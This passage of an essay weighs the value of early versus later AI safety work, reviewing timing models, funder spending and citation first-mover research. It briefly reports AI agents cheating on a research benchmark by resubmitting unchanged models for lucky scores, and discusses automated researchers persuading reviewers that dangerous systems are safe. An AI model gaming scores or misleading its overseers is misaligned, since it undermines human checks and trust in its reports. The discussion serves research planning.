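Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report put numbers on the uncertain-deadline argument. By "AI soon" he meant that people would first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within 20 years, and by "AI later" that they would have to do so 20 to 70 years on. He compared a little extra safety work aimed at one case with the same amount of work aimed at the other:

value of soon work / value of later work = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

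S stands for AI soon and L for AI later. For each case, p is its probability, n is how relevant present work is to it, given nearsightedness, and r is the total work the problem will have received by the time anyone needs the solution. The ratio of the r terms has the later case on top because the model assumes logarithmic returns.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates. They discussed the probabilities before giving them, but not the other two ratios.

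| Ratio | Number of estimates | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon to later | 8 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work, later to soon | 5 | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |

The medians multiply to about 3, which means extra work aimed at AI arriving soon was about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at AI arriving later, even though these researchers thought the early scenario was less than a quarter as likely. This is almost entirely because so few people would have worked on the problem by then. Cotton-Barratt also suspected that researchers avoid early scenarios for fear of looking silly. Someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening will very probably seem, afterwards, to have wasted that time.

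The answer of 3 is very uncertain. Multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that using another person's estimates could reverse the preference, and he hesitated to take the output at face value. His firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other.

Nor does the figure tell us how much more an early year of work is worth than a late one, since both kinds of work in the comparison would take place in 2015. The part of the model that bears on that question is the ratio of total work, with its median of 10. Even this depends on the assumption that present work leaves the amount of other people's work unchanged, which Cotton-Barratt thought was inaccurate. (In a second model, present work attracts more work later, and the preference tips towards AI later.)

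Those dates and estimates are now old, and more than half of the "soon" period, which runs to 2035, has passed. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, makes a similar comparison using dates for fully automated AI research and development, in which AI systems do all the work of building better AI. Its scenarios are the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The first two fall within Cotton-Barratt's "soon" period.

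Forethought doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are, so it gives no figure to replace the 0.22. Present work has probably become more relevant to the nearest scenario, because Forethought expects one of the current leading companies to build the system if it arrives by 2027, and researchers can already study those companies' models. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If all the work on AI safety grew at those rates, the total would be two to six times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027, and six to fifty-five times as large by the end of 2045. The 2015 median of 10 is above the range for 2035 but within the range for 2045.

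Forethought also considers how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, which the 2015 model left out. Its authors put that value 30% to 50% higher for 2035 than for 2027, so work aimed at 2027 has to reduce the risk by correspondingly more to be worth as much. They think researchers who already know the field and can start at once may well manage this. Funders may not, because it is hard to spend a lot of money well in so short a time. The authors also say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day.

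A newer uncertainty is how much of the work AI systems will do. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the view that most safety work will happen at "crunch time", shortly before the danger, so work done now matters little. Suppose AI systems contribute a million units to a field where people contribute a thousand. If human and AI work add up, an extra human unit raises the total by about 0.0001%. But if AI work multiplies what people have already worked out, an extra human unit raises the product by 0.1%, however much the AI systems do.

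The AI systems may also arrive too late to help. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* describes one future in which AI solves key safety problems in 2030, two years before it can greatly speed up the development of more capable AI. In another, one year brings as much progress in capabilities as the decade from 2015 to 2025, while safety research speeds up only in 2032 because it depends on new conceptual insights. In that case, the field needs safety research before most of the AI labour is available, so it has to rely largely on what people have worked out by then.

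## Which kinds of work gain or lose from being done early?

A unit of AI safety work can be a proof about one particular design, a lecture that brings three students into the field, or a year of someone's doctorate. The calculations so far have mostly treated these as interchangeable, but Ord argued in his 2014 essay that some kinds of work lose most of their value when done early and others gain a lot. Of the five effects he described, nearsightedness is a reason to wait, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth are reasons to start early.

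### Ord's five effects

His example of nearsightedness is someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later learn that AI was not the largest risk, or that regulation would have done more than research. Nobody could blame her for not knowing this, but she could have chosen better if she had waited.

*Course setting* is work that changes the direction of later work. Ord imagined a community that trains many specialists for one risk when it should be training generalists. The sooner somebody notices, the fewer people get the wrong training. Suppose a field will do 1,000 researcher-years of work, half of it on questions that don't matter. Someone who corrects this after 10 researcher-years saves 495, while someone who corrects it after 900 saves 50.

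Ord used "self-improvement" to mean lasting gains in a person's or an organisation's abilities that take little upkeep. A degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, because its holder has more years to use it. He also counted anything that makes an organisation less likely to collapse.

Growth means using labour now to have more labour later. The simplest way is to invest money, which at a real return of a few percent doubles in two or three decades. Ord thought recruiting people could do far better, and that an early hour of it might well produce a hundred hours of later work. If a movement doubles every three years, an hour becomes two in three years, about ten in ten years and about a hundred in twenty. Recruitment therefore loses value as the time when the labour is needed gets closer, while research on the specific problem becomes more useful.

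The last effect is *serial depth*, the number of steps in a problem that have to be done one after another, however many people are working on it. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, and a long line of research may be similar. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, so they don't justify starting decades ahead.

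Ord guessed that specific research may lose more than nine-tenths of its value when people do it too early. He found it equally plausible that work on growth or on setting a better direction would produce ten times as much value. He had no data for either guess. If he meant both as comparisons with the same late research, an early hour of recruiting is worth more than a hundred early hours of specific research. A survey had recently given 2040 as experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, so he recommended about a decade of mostly preparatory work, followed by more research on specific risks.

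He allowed for some specific research early on. It might show whether a risk was credible, or give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. It would also help to hold a movement together, since people drift away from a cause that stays abstract for too long. In each case, the early research is valuable because it leads to growth or better course setting. The same may be true of the first serious book on a danger, which could do a great deal of good by persuading able people to take up the subject, even if all its technical conclusions turned out to be useless. So the claim that early contributions are worth more is more plausible for work that recruits or redirects people than for technical results.

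Ord later added a note to the essay calling Cotton-Barratt's uncertain-deadline argument a major further reason for early research on specific risks. He accepted that the effect could be large and described such research as a hedge.

### When work attracts more work

Cotton-Barratt's first model, which favoured work on "AI soon", assumed that present work has no effect on how much others do. His second model takes the opposite extreme, in which the work already done on each problem drives exponential growth in the total. If somebody raises that total by 1%, it will always be 1% higher than it would otherwise have been.

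Under logarithmic returns, the benefit of that 1% is

ln(1.01x) − ln(x) = ln(1.01) ≈ 0.01

where x is the total work by the time of the need. The x cancels, so the boost is worth the same whether the need comes in five years or fifty. What does matter is how much work people have done so far, because one more unit is a larger share of a small total. If h is the work done so far, then

value of soon work / value of later work = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

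Cotton-Barratt collected five estimates of the second ratio from his colleagues, ranging from 1 to 10 with a median of 3. Multiplying that median by the 0.22 for the probabilities gives 0.66, so work aimed at AI arriving later came out about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at AI arriving sooner.

The result reverses because the two models treat an extra researcher-year differently. In the first model, it stays a single researcher-year while other people add more work, so it is a tiny part of the total by the time of a late need. That dilution gave work on the early scenario a tenfold advantage, which outweighed the scenario's low probability. In the second model, the extra year grows along with the field, so it isn't diluted. The early scenario keeps only a smaller advantage, because people had done about a third as much work on it.

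The second formula also omits the relevance of present work, which favoured the early scenario by a factor of 1.5 in the first formula. Including it changes the answer to 0.99, essentially a tie. Omitting it may be reasonable, because people attracted by today's work can later turn to whatever seems useful then.

This model matters more to the claim about early contributions than the comparison it was built for does. The displacement objection rests on the assumption that others would do the same amount of work whatever the pioneer did. If work leads to more work, a unit done when the field's total is 10 raises the final total by 10%, while a unit done when the total is 1,000 raises it by 0.1%. The early unit is worth nearly a hundred times as much, even with a fixed deadline. Displacement can't cancel this difference, because some of the later workers are in the field only because of the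 early one.

Cotton-Barratt called his assumptions probably unrealistic. His argument requires that earlier work causes the field's growth and that this growth continues until the need arrives. But people may join AI safety because a chatbot alarmed them. If most join for that reason, the field loses only one researcher when a pioneer stays away.

Levelling off does less damage to the argument. Suppose ten researchers recruit others, so that their field doubles in size every three years until it stops at 1,000. An eleventh researcher at the start would put it about five months ahead. Once growth has stopped, the field has no more researchers than it would have had without her. It has still gained five months of work by a thousand people, or about 400 researcher-years, far more than she could do in a career. (The recruits would have done something else with their time, and if that was also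 valuable, the gain to the world is smaller than the gain to the field.)

### When founders choose a poor direction

Mistakes can multiply in the same way. Suppose a founder's agenda attracts 100 researcher-years that people would otherwise have spent on an agenda twice as productive. The field loses the equivalent of 50 researcher-years of the better work, which is more than the founder is likely to make up for with a year of their own research.

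*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) gives an example from physics of how long such a mistake can last. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Physics recovered because experiments can refute its theories, but physicists gave up the aether only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

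Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think this kind of correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology. They are more worried about *alignment*, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If researchers wrongly believe that a very capable system is safe, the first clear evidence that they are wrong could be a catastrophe. A poor founding agenda could therefore survive longer in AI safety than in physics.

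A recent experiment illustrates on a small scale how earlier literature steers later work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of AI agents read the published research on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models and then invented training methods to reduce them. For sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the agents' methods were variations on one approach, which built on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used the same general type of training.

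The agents did move to a different type of training on two of the ten problems, once it scored better. When Chen and colleagues made agents discard any idea that a judge rated as too familiar, the resulting methods scored at least as well on the tests the agents were trying to improve. In separate audits, the more novel method was much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. These agents got a score for every attempt, so they could see when to switch. Human researchers working on systems that don't exist yet have no such score, so they could follow a poor agenda for much longer.

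Setting a field's direction early is more valuable because the field might start badly, but the people who try to correct its direction have as little foresight as everyone else. A young field can limit the damage from a poor start by keeping several research agendas going, even when most of its members favour one.

### Can a larger field make up for lost time?

If researchers can work in parallel, a growing field soon makes up for work that an early researcher would have done. It can't make up the lost time on a fully serial problem, where each step depends on the one before. If such a problem has ten steps that each take a year, starting a year later delays the solution by a year, however many researchers join.

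This gives a strong reason to start in time, but it doesn't make the first step worth more than the seventh, since a year lost at either step delays the solution by a year.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has worked on AI safety since 2005, has claimed that alignment researchers "don't stack", meaning that a team four times as large doesn't finish in a quarter of the time. If he is right, many researchers recruited shortly before the work is needed can't replace a few who started long before.

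One reply is that researchers can explore in parallel even if they don't speed one another up. Suppose four researchers each spend ten years on a different approach, and each approach has an independent 25% chance of working. None of them finishes sooner than she would alone, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 68%, compared with 25% for a single researcher. The reply is weaker if all four approaches depend on the same doubtful assumption, and it fails if every workable approach takes fifteen years and only ten remain.

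In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents worked in groups of five and could read one another's results in a shared forum. Without the forum, agents in a run on sycophancy closed 17.1% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, instead of 23.3%. In a similar comparison, removing the survey of earlier literature lowered the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. Both results suggest that researchers gain from the work of others, including work done before they arrived. But each condition was a single run, so the differences may be luck. The problems were also unusually easy to divide, since an agent could train a model and get a score in half an hour.

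### The case for waiting

Robin Hanson doubted that people can do much about a technology's dangers before they have the technology. In an interview with AI Impacts, he said that most safety work deals with things that have already gone wrong on a small scale. Car crashes are frequent and local, so engineers can learn from them. Engineers do sometimes prepare for accidents that have never happened, as when they design a nuclear power plant. But to ask what would follow if a strut broke or a pipe burst, they need a particular design, not an abstract description.

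In the Overcoming Bias post *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) made the same objection to planning how to control AI systems before seeing how they do concrete tasks, and repeated his point about saving money until later.

In the interview, Hanson also applied the argument to recruitment. He said a field should exist just before people need it, so building should start when the time left until the need roughly matches the time it takes to build the field. At least when the need is very far off, this contradicts Ord's view that growth favours an early start, because a field that forms a century too soon has to survive for generations before it is useful. Hanson suggested setting up a system to track progress in AI so that people could tell when to start building the field.

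He accepted one exception. If AI might arrive all at once, with no small accidents beforehand, people can influence it only before it arrives. Even if the average wait were two centuries, the chance of arrival next year would be about 0.5%, which he agreed was high enough to act on. He thought this scenario possible but overrated, because technology mostly improves through many small steps. He cited the record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which even the biggest jumps are a small part of the total improvement.

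Hanson's estimate of a century or more is far longer than many recent forecasts. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord reports that the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about fifty years to about five in the space of five years. His median date for transformative AI is 2038. He defines this as AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. If the need is roughly that close, Hanson's rule no longer counts against building the field.

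His demand for concrete systems does not depend on the date. In 2019 he was happy for people to work on problems they already faced, such as computer security and faked videos. Misbehaving language models are now such a problem, so his demand now supports a lot of research. His argument still counts against detailed plans for systems unlike any that exist.

### Waiting for cheap automated research

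Chen and colleagues provide a newer reason to wait. They gave each team of AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, up to 48 hours to propose methods, train a small model with each one and try to improve on the score. For all ten kinds of bad behaviour, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

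For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours proposing a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten problems. On all seven, the agents' best method outperformed the best human one, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven, because the humans had one attempt and never saw a result, while the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of about 150.

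The agents cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour. If an hour of each were equally useful, a funder who had waited for the agents could buy about 37 times as much research with the same money. An investment that earns 8.5% a year takes 44 years to grow that much. The prospect of cheaper researchers is therefore a much stronger reason to save than interest is.

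But the agents relied on work people had already done, including the tests for each kind of bad behaviour and the papers the agents read at the start. Chen and colleagues point out that if a failure has no test, the agents have nothing to improve against. They also found that giving agents a human researcher's idea to start from made no difference to the results. However, the agents without such an idea had read the same human-written papers, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

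Cheap automated research lowers the value of doing routine, measurable work early, but it raises the value of early work that identifies a danger and finds a way to measure it, because every automated researcher can then build on that work.

People also need a way to check what automated researchers produce. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even agents that don't intend sabotage could convince people that a dangerous system is safe. Many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement about them is systematically flawed. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

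Agents built from the same model may also share mistakes. Suppose ten studies conclude that a system is safe, and each had a 10% chance of reaching that conclusion wrongly. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If their errors all come from the same hidden flaw, the chance is still 10%. Someone who assumed the errors were independent when they were shared would be far too confident, even after reading every study carefully.

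Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. This rate is low, but it includes only the cheating that their monitor, itself a language model, could detect. People need methods for checking automated research before they can depend on it, so this is a case of serial depth in which they can't leave the first step to the agents. Bowkis and colleagues say there has been minimal progress on training agents to do the hard-to-check tasks reliably.

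### How fast should a funder spend?

Cook and Corlouer included several of these effects in their model of a funder's spending, and the results mostly favoured spending sooner. They guessed that the research a funder buys loses 3% of its value a year as it becomes outdated, and that the influence it buys loses half its value in under three years. Unspent money in the model grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%.

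The assumption in Cook and Corlouer's model that counts most heavily against waiting is that rushed spending buys less research. In their central case, the research a funder gains in a year is proportional to that year's spending raised to the power 0.3, so doubling the spending adds only 23%. If we ignore interest and decay, $10 million spread evenly over ten years buys five times as much research as $10 million spent in a single year. This is close to Ord's point about serial depth, because one frantic year can't replace ten steady ones. The assumption may overstate the future loss from rushing, since a funder who can hire thousands of AI agents at short notice might lose much less. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge as a limitation that their model keeps returns to spending constant over time.

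They also considered a "fire alarm", a period just before human-level AI arrives when the funder knows it is coming. Hanson's tracking system would ideally provide one. When the funder had six months' warning and could spend 10% of its money in that time, the model's measure of success rose by 36%. The prospect of a warning also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm, though one might expect it to favour saving.

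Timing matters much more in some cases than in others. Cook and Corlouer compared the best schedule with a steady 4% a year, split evenly between research and influence. The best schedule does 39% better if the median arrival date is 2030 and safety is of medium difficulty, but less than 2% better if the median is 2050 and safety is hard, partly because the best rate in that case is close to 4%.

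Cook, who supplied the estimates, wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, and sometimes no more. He based the 20% growth rate on an estimate that the effective altruism community had $32.3 billion in 2022, including Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion fortune. Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, collapsed the month after the model came out. Without his fortune, the same arithmetic gives growth of about 7% a year. Slower growth lowers the best spending rate in the model, though Cook and Corlouer found that it was still higher than the rate at which funders were spending. The collapse also showed that savings can disappear before anyone uses them.

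### Slow projects and an unknown date

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single arrival date for transformative AI. He gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan, write and publish it and reach readers. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, so a book begun now keeps 80% of the value it would have if time were unlimited. Someone who planned around a single date four years away would not start the book.

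The 80% figure is too high for a book that mainly brings people into the field, because those people need training. A reader who finds the book in 2031 and takes seven years to become a useful researcher will be ready in 2038, Ord's median date, so this part of the book's value falls by about half.

Ord's list of slow projects also includes founding a research field, building a movement and completing a doctorate. Someone's best option, ignoring AI timelines, might take five to ten years to produce results. Ord guesses that it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for timelines, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He also thinks AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work today. He says this neglect sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project will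 finish too late.

His advice has changed since 2014, when he recommended about a decade of preparation before most of the specific research. That decade has passed, so by his old schedule it is time for the research, but he now suspects that people working on AI risk undervalue slow projects, because so many of them concentrate on the next few years. The change makes sense if returns diminish within each kind of work as well as across the whole field. One more person preparing for advanced AI to arrive early adds a lot when few others are doing so, but once most people in the field are, slow projects may be more neglected.

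Ord recalls that when he met the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. Hundreds of people now work in it. A field founded in 2026 that grew at the same pace would reach that size around 2036. Ord's estimates put the chance that this would be too late at somewhat less than even.

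## Do citations show that first papers matter more?

Most of the numbers so far have been assumptions or guesses, but citations are actual records. In several fields, the first papers have many times more citations than papers published soon afterwards. This doesn't by itself show that early contributions are worth more, because researchers tend to cite papers that others already cite. That habit alone can give the first papers a huge lead, even in a field where every paper is equally good.

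### How citations attract more citations

In 1965 the physicist and historian of science Derek de Solla Price reported that most papers have few citations while a few have very many. He later proposed that this happens because the more citations a paper already has, the more likely researchers are to cite it. Network scientists now call this *preferential attachment*.

In Price's model, each new paper cites m earlier papers on average. The chance that it cites a particular paper is proportional to k + r, where k is the number of citations that paper already has and r is a positive constant. Without r, nobody would cite a new paper, because every paper starts with no citations. If r is 6.38, a paper with 100 citations is about 17 times as likely to gain the next one as a paper with none, regardless of what the two papers contain.

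The physicist Mark Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, worked out how many citations a paper should expect from its publication rank. He solved the model exactly, but an approximate derivation is short. In a field of n papers, the average paper has about m citations, so the values of k + r for all the papers add up to n(m + r). The next paper makes m citations, and a paper that already has k can expect to gain this many of them:

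m(k + r) / (n(m + r))

So whenever the field grows by 1%, a paper's k + r grows by m/(m + r) of 1%. Newman writes that fraction as 1/(α − 1), where α = 2 + r/m. The ith paper has no citations when it appears, and by the time the field has n papers it can expect

r(t^(−1/(α−1)) − 1)

citations, where t = i/n is its place in the order of publication as a fraction of the whole. The first papers have a t close to 0, and the latest has a t of 1.

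For the field Newman studied most closely, α was 2.28 and r was 6.38. With those values, a paper at t = 0.05 should have about 60 citations and one at t = 0.15 about 22.

Early papers get their lead because authors have to cite something, and at first there are few papers to choose from. They keep it because k + r grows at the same percentage rate for every paper. The tenth paper's k + r stays about 37 times the thousandth's, however large the field becomes.

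### Newman's test on real fields

Newman needed a field with a clear beginning, and he chose his own, the physics of networks. Physicists published almost nothing on it before the late 1990s. He started with five well-known early works, added the physics papers that cited them, and left out review articles. This gave him 2,407 papers from June 1998 to June 2008.

He estimated α and r from how unequally citations were spread among the papers, without using the order of publication. Comparing the formula with that order was therefore a real test, and it fit quite well. The middle column below shows the formula's average over the papers in each tenth of the sequence.

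| Part of the sequence | Average citations from the formula | Average citations Newman found |
|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 124 | 101 |
| Second tenth | 22 | 26 |
| Last tenth | 0.3 | 0.08 |

(The formula's average for the first tenth is twice the 60 it gives for the middle of that tenth, because the first few papers have so many citations.)

The last tenth has few citations mainly because those papers had only just come out. The drop from 101 to 26 between the first and second tenths is more informative, since the second appeared only a little later.

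Newman built his collection around papers he already knew were famous, which could have biased the result. The two most famous, one by Watts and Strogatz and one by Barabási and Albert, had 5,202 citations between them, but without them the first tenth would still average about 80 citations per paper. A bigger problem is that Newman picked a subject that had attracted thousands of papers, so his data exclude the first papers on subjects that nobody took up.

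He found a lead of similar size in 24 years of papers on strange matter, a hypothetical form of matter that contains strange quarks. Papers from about 1999 to 2001 had more citations than the formula gives, which he attributed to real scientific developments at the time.

The pattern did not appear in research on neural stem cells in adult animals. Earlier papers had more citations, but only in proportion to their age, as if researchers had cited every paper at about the same rate. Newman argued that this was because the subject had never been a separate field. Biologists were already studying neural stem cells in general, so the first papers on adult ones competed with many existing papers for citations.

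A paper's rank therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of its field. The first paper on the safety of a new kind of AI model might rank first in its subfield, five-hundredth in AI safety and fifty-thousandth in machine learning. If its readers mostly cite machine learning papers, being first in the subfield may bring it no advantage.

### The very first paper

Dodds, Dewhurst and colleagues (2016) found in *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* that the very first paper may have an even larger lead. They studied a 1955 model by the economist Herbert Simon, which Price's model builds on. In Simon's model, a population starts with one member. At each step a new member either starts a new group, with probability ρ, or joins the group of a randomly chosen existing member, so larger groups are more likely to grow. If groups represent papers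 and members represent citations, papers with more citations are more likely to be cited again.

If ρ is 0.01, the second group appears after about 100 steps, and until then everybody is in the first group. The first group therefore ends up about 1/ρ times (here, 100 times) as large as the sizes of the later groups would suggest. Simon's original analysis missed this because his approximation smoothed it away.

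In a real example, Dodds and colleagues compared the paper in which Barabási and Albert introduced the term "scale-free network" with 692 later papers that have "scale-free networks" in their titles. They estimated ρ at 0.11 from how citations fell with rank among the later papers. The original paper should therefore have had about nine times as many citations as the trend implied, and it had 9.8 times as many. The close match may be partly luck, because the estimate of ρ had a standard error of 0.09. Values one standard error away, 0.02 and 0.20, would have predicted 50 times and 5 times as many.

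Being early is also much less reliable than being first. When Dodds and colleagues ran the model a thousand times, the final rank of a group that arrived tenth or later typically varied by a factor of about 100 between runs. About half of all groups never gained a second member.

### What a citation lead is evidence of

In Price's model, the first papers in a field receive far more citations than later ones, "essentially regardless of content", as Newman put it. Newman joked that a scientist who wants to be famous should write a modest paper in next year's hottest field instead of an outstanding one in this year's.

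This makes citations a poor test of diminishing returns. With Newman's values, the hundredth paper's k + r is about a thirty-seventh of the first paper's. Under logarithmic returns, the hundredth unit of work is worth a hundredth of the first. All the papers in the model are equally good and returns don't diminish at all, but the decline in citations could easily be mistaken for steeply diminishing returns. A citation lead by itself is therefore no evidence for or against the first papers being more valuable, since they would be ahead either way. For the same reason, studies of whether researchers achieve less as their fields grow need a measure of output other than citations.

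Citation counts are also weak evidence of counterfactual value. In the model, each new paper makes the same number of citations whatever papers exist. If the first paper had never appeared, the second would have been first and would have collected most of the citations the first one received. Likewise, in the field with ten problems, everyone moved up one place if Ada stayed away.

Newman thought it right to cite a paper for being first. In his view, whoever brings an issue to scientists' attention deserves credit, even if the paper's details turn out not to matter.

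His data do suggest that content matters to some extent. More early papers than the model predicts had only a handful of citations, so being early did not help all of them. Some late papers also had far more citations than they could plausibly have got from preferential attachment, which gives most new citations to the oldest papers.

### Papers that outdo their date

Newman suggested looking for such papers by comparing each one only with papers published at about the same time. He calculated how many standard deviations a paper's citation count was above the average for that group, which is its *z-score*. The 1998 paper by Watts and Strogatz, with 2,623 citations, scored 7.1. A 2006 paper by Ohtsuki and colleagues on the evolution of cooperation had only 63 citations but scored 7.2.

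The papers with the highest scores were spread roughly evenly over the ten years, largely because of the method. If early papers really were twice as valuable on average, subtracting the average for their date would remove that difference too. The even spread therefore doesn't show that good work is as common late in a field's life as at the start. Z-scores can help to find the best papers of each period, but not to compare the quality of papers from different periods. Any new test of the claim that uses age-adjusted citations will have to address this problem.

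Five years later, in *Prediction of highly cited papers*, Newman (2013) followed up on the fifty highest-scoring papers among those with at least five citations in 2008. Their median gain was 238 citations, compared with about 16 in randomly drawn groups of fifty papers that had started with the same total number of citations.

That fifteenfold difference probably overstates how well the method works. Newman matched the groups on their total citations, and one or two famous papers can supply much of a group's total while the typical paper in it has very few. Growth rates are a safer comparison. The median high scorer had 5.2 times as many citations in 2013 as in 2008, compared with 2.2 times for the random groups. Citations to the fifty papers with the most citations in 2008 grew by a factor of only 2.5, not much more than the 2.0 for all papers, which is roughly what preferential attachment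 predicts.

So the high scorers had some advantage beyond their date and their existing citations, which could well be their content. However, many of them were recent, and recent papers would also have gained citations faster if researchers lose interest in papers as they age.

### When papers age

Price's model has no such loss of interest, and its first papers stay ahead forever. Medo, Cimini and Gualdi (2011), in *Temporal effects in the growth of networks*, considered this unrealistic for several real systems. They examined 450,084 papers that the American Physical Society published between 1893 and 2009. They defined a paper's *relevance* in a given period as the number of citations it gained divided by the number preferential attachment would predict from its existing citation count.

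Relevance fell quickly. Among the papers that ended up with the most citations, it dropped by a factor of 100 in less than three years. After ten years or more it fell very slowly or not at all.

Medo and colleagues then built a model in which a paper's chance of a new citation is proportional to its existing citations multiplied by its relevance. If relevance fades fast enough, a paper's final citation count depends on its total relevance over its lifetime and no longer on when it appeared. The count grows exponentially with total relevance, so if one paper can expect 10 citations, a paper with twice its total relevance can expect 100. Modest differences between papers are therefore enough to give a few of them far more citations than the rest.

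In this model, citations can be just as unequal as in Price's, although being first gives no lasting advantage. So when a few papers have most of a field's citations, we can't infer from that alone whether they got them by being early or by being better. The order of publication can help distinguish the two explanations, and in network physics it supported Price's model. But Newman's data on that field covered only ten years, and he acknowledged that real citations depart from preferential attachment, especially over long periods.

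High relevance need not mean high quality, since a fashionable topic or a well-known author may also attract citations. Shi, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Discoverers in scientific citation data*, found some evidence that quality plays a part. They identified physicists who had repeatedly been among the first to cite papers that later became very popular. New papers first cited by one of these physicists averaged 16.7 citations after ten years, compared with 9.9 for all papers with at least one citation.

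Perhaps these physicists recognise good work. But they may also be influential, with followers who copy their references, in which case their attention made the papers popular. Papers first cited by physicists whose own work had many citations did less well, averaging 14.4, which makes fame a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### Similar papers, published at different times

Comparing papers on the same subject can reduce the differences in content. Kong, Martin-Gutierrez and Karimi (2021) did this in *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* to find out why physics papers led by women have fewer citations. They paired papers led by men with papers led by women if their reference lists overlapped more than chance could explain. Their method adjusted for the classic papers that nearly everyone in a subfield cites.

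When the two papers had appeared within three years of each other, the difference in citations between men and women was not statistically significant in any of the ten subfields. Across all pairs, whatever the gap in time, the earlier paper tended to have more citations. The correlation between the gap in years and the gap in citations was −0.19, or −0.41 when calculated from ranks instead of raw numbers. (It is negative because Kong and colleagues subtracted the woman's publication year and citations from the man's, so a man who published earlier has a negative gap in years.)

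They attributed the pattern to a first-mover advantage, but a paper that appeared ten years before its partner also had ten more years to collect citations. The correlations don't separate the effect of this extra time from an advantage of being first. Two papers with overlapping references also aren't necessarily equally good, since the earlier one may contain an idea that the later one only applies. And the effect was modest. With a correlation of −0.19, the gap in years accounts for less than 4% of the variation in the citation gap. The published version has a more cautious title, *Influence of the first-mover advantage on the gender disparities in physics citations* (2022).

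Fourie (2026), in *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications*, studied a different advantage, attracting readers soon after publication, which a paper can have even in an old field. He used annual citation counts for 1,262 articles from four economic history journals. Among articles from the same journal and year, one with twice as many citations after two years had about 72% more citations after five to eight years. Of two finance articles published in the same journal in 2018, one went from 4 citations after two years to 6 after eight, and the other went from 23 to 72.

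Preferential attachment would explain this, but so would quality, because a better article should attract more citations both early and late. Fourie tried to separate the two by checking how well other facts about each article, such as its topic, its length and whether its authors worked at a leading university, explained its early citations. They accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The unexplained part predicted later citations nearly as well as the explained part. It may reflect luck, but it also includes any quality his measures missed, and Fourie said he couldn't separate the two with his data.

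Fourie's best evidence that something other than quality affects citations is an article's position within its issue. Each place further back was associated with about 5% fewer early citations and 6% fewer later ones. Position doesn't change an article's content, though editors may put the articles they think best at the front. They did tend to put well-known authors there, but the effect remained after Fourie accounted for this.

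### Separating luck from quality

Each field has only one history, so nobody can check whether its most famous papers would also have become famous in a different one. An experiment can create several histories. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, and their downloads served as a measure of each song's quality. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

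Salganik and colleagues randomly divided this second set of people into eight "worlds", and each person saw only the downloads in their own world. Every song started with zero downloads, so any differences between the worlds had to come from chance and participants' influence on one another. In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently. Inequality grew in a second experiment, in which the website listed songs in order of popularity. The same song could be a hit in one world and do poorly in another, and this happened more when social influence was stronger.

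Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If citations work similarly, a founding paper with thousands of them is probably not one of the worst in its field, but it could easily be an average one that gained an early lead.

Researchers presumably examine a paper more carefully than teenagers examine a free song, so quality should have more influence on a paper's success. But all 48 songs were available from the start, while the first paper in a field has no competitors for a time, so its lead could depend even less on quality than a hit song's.

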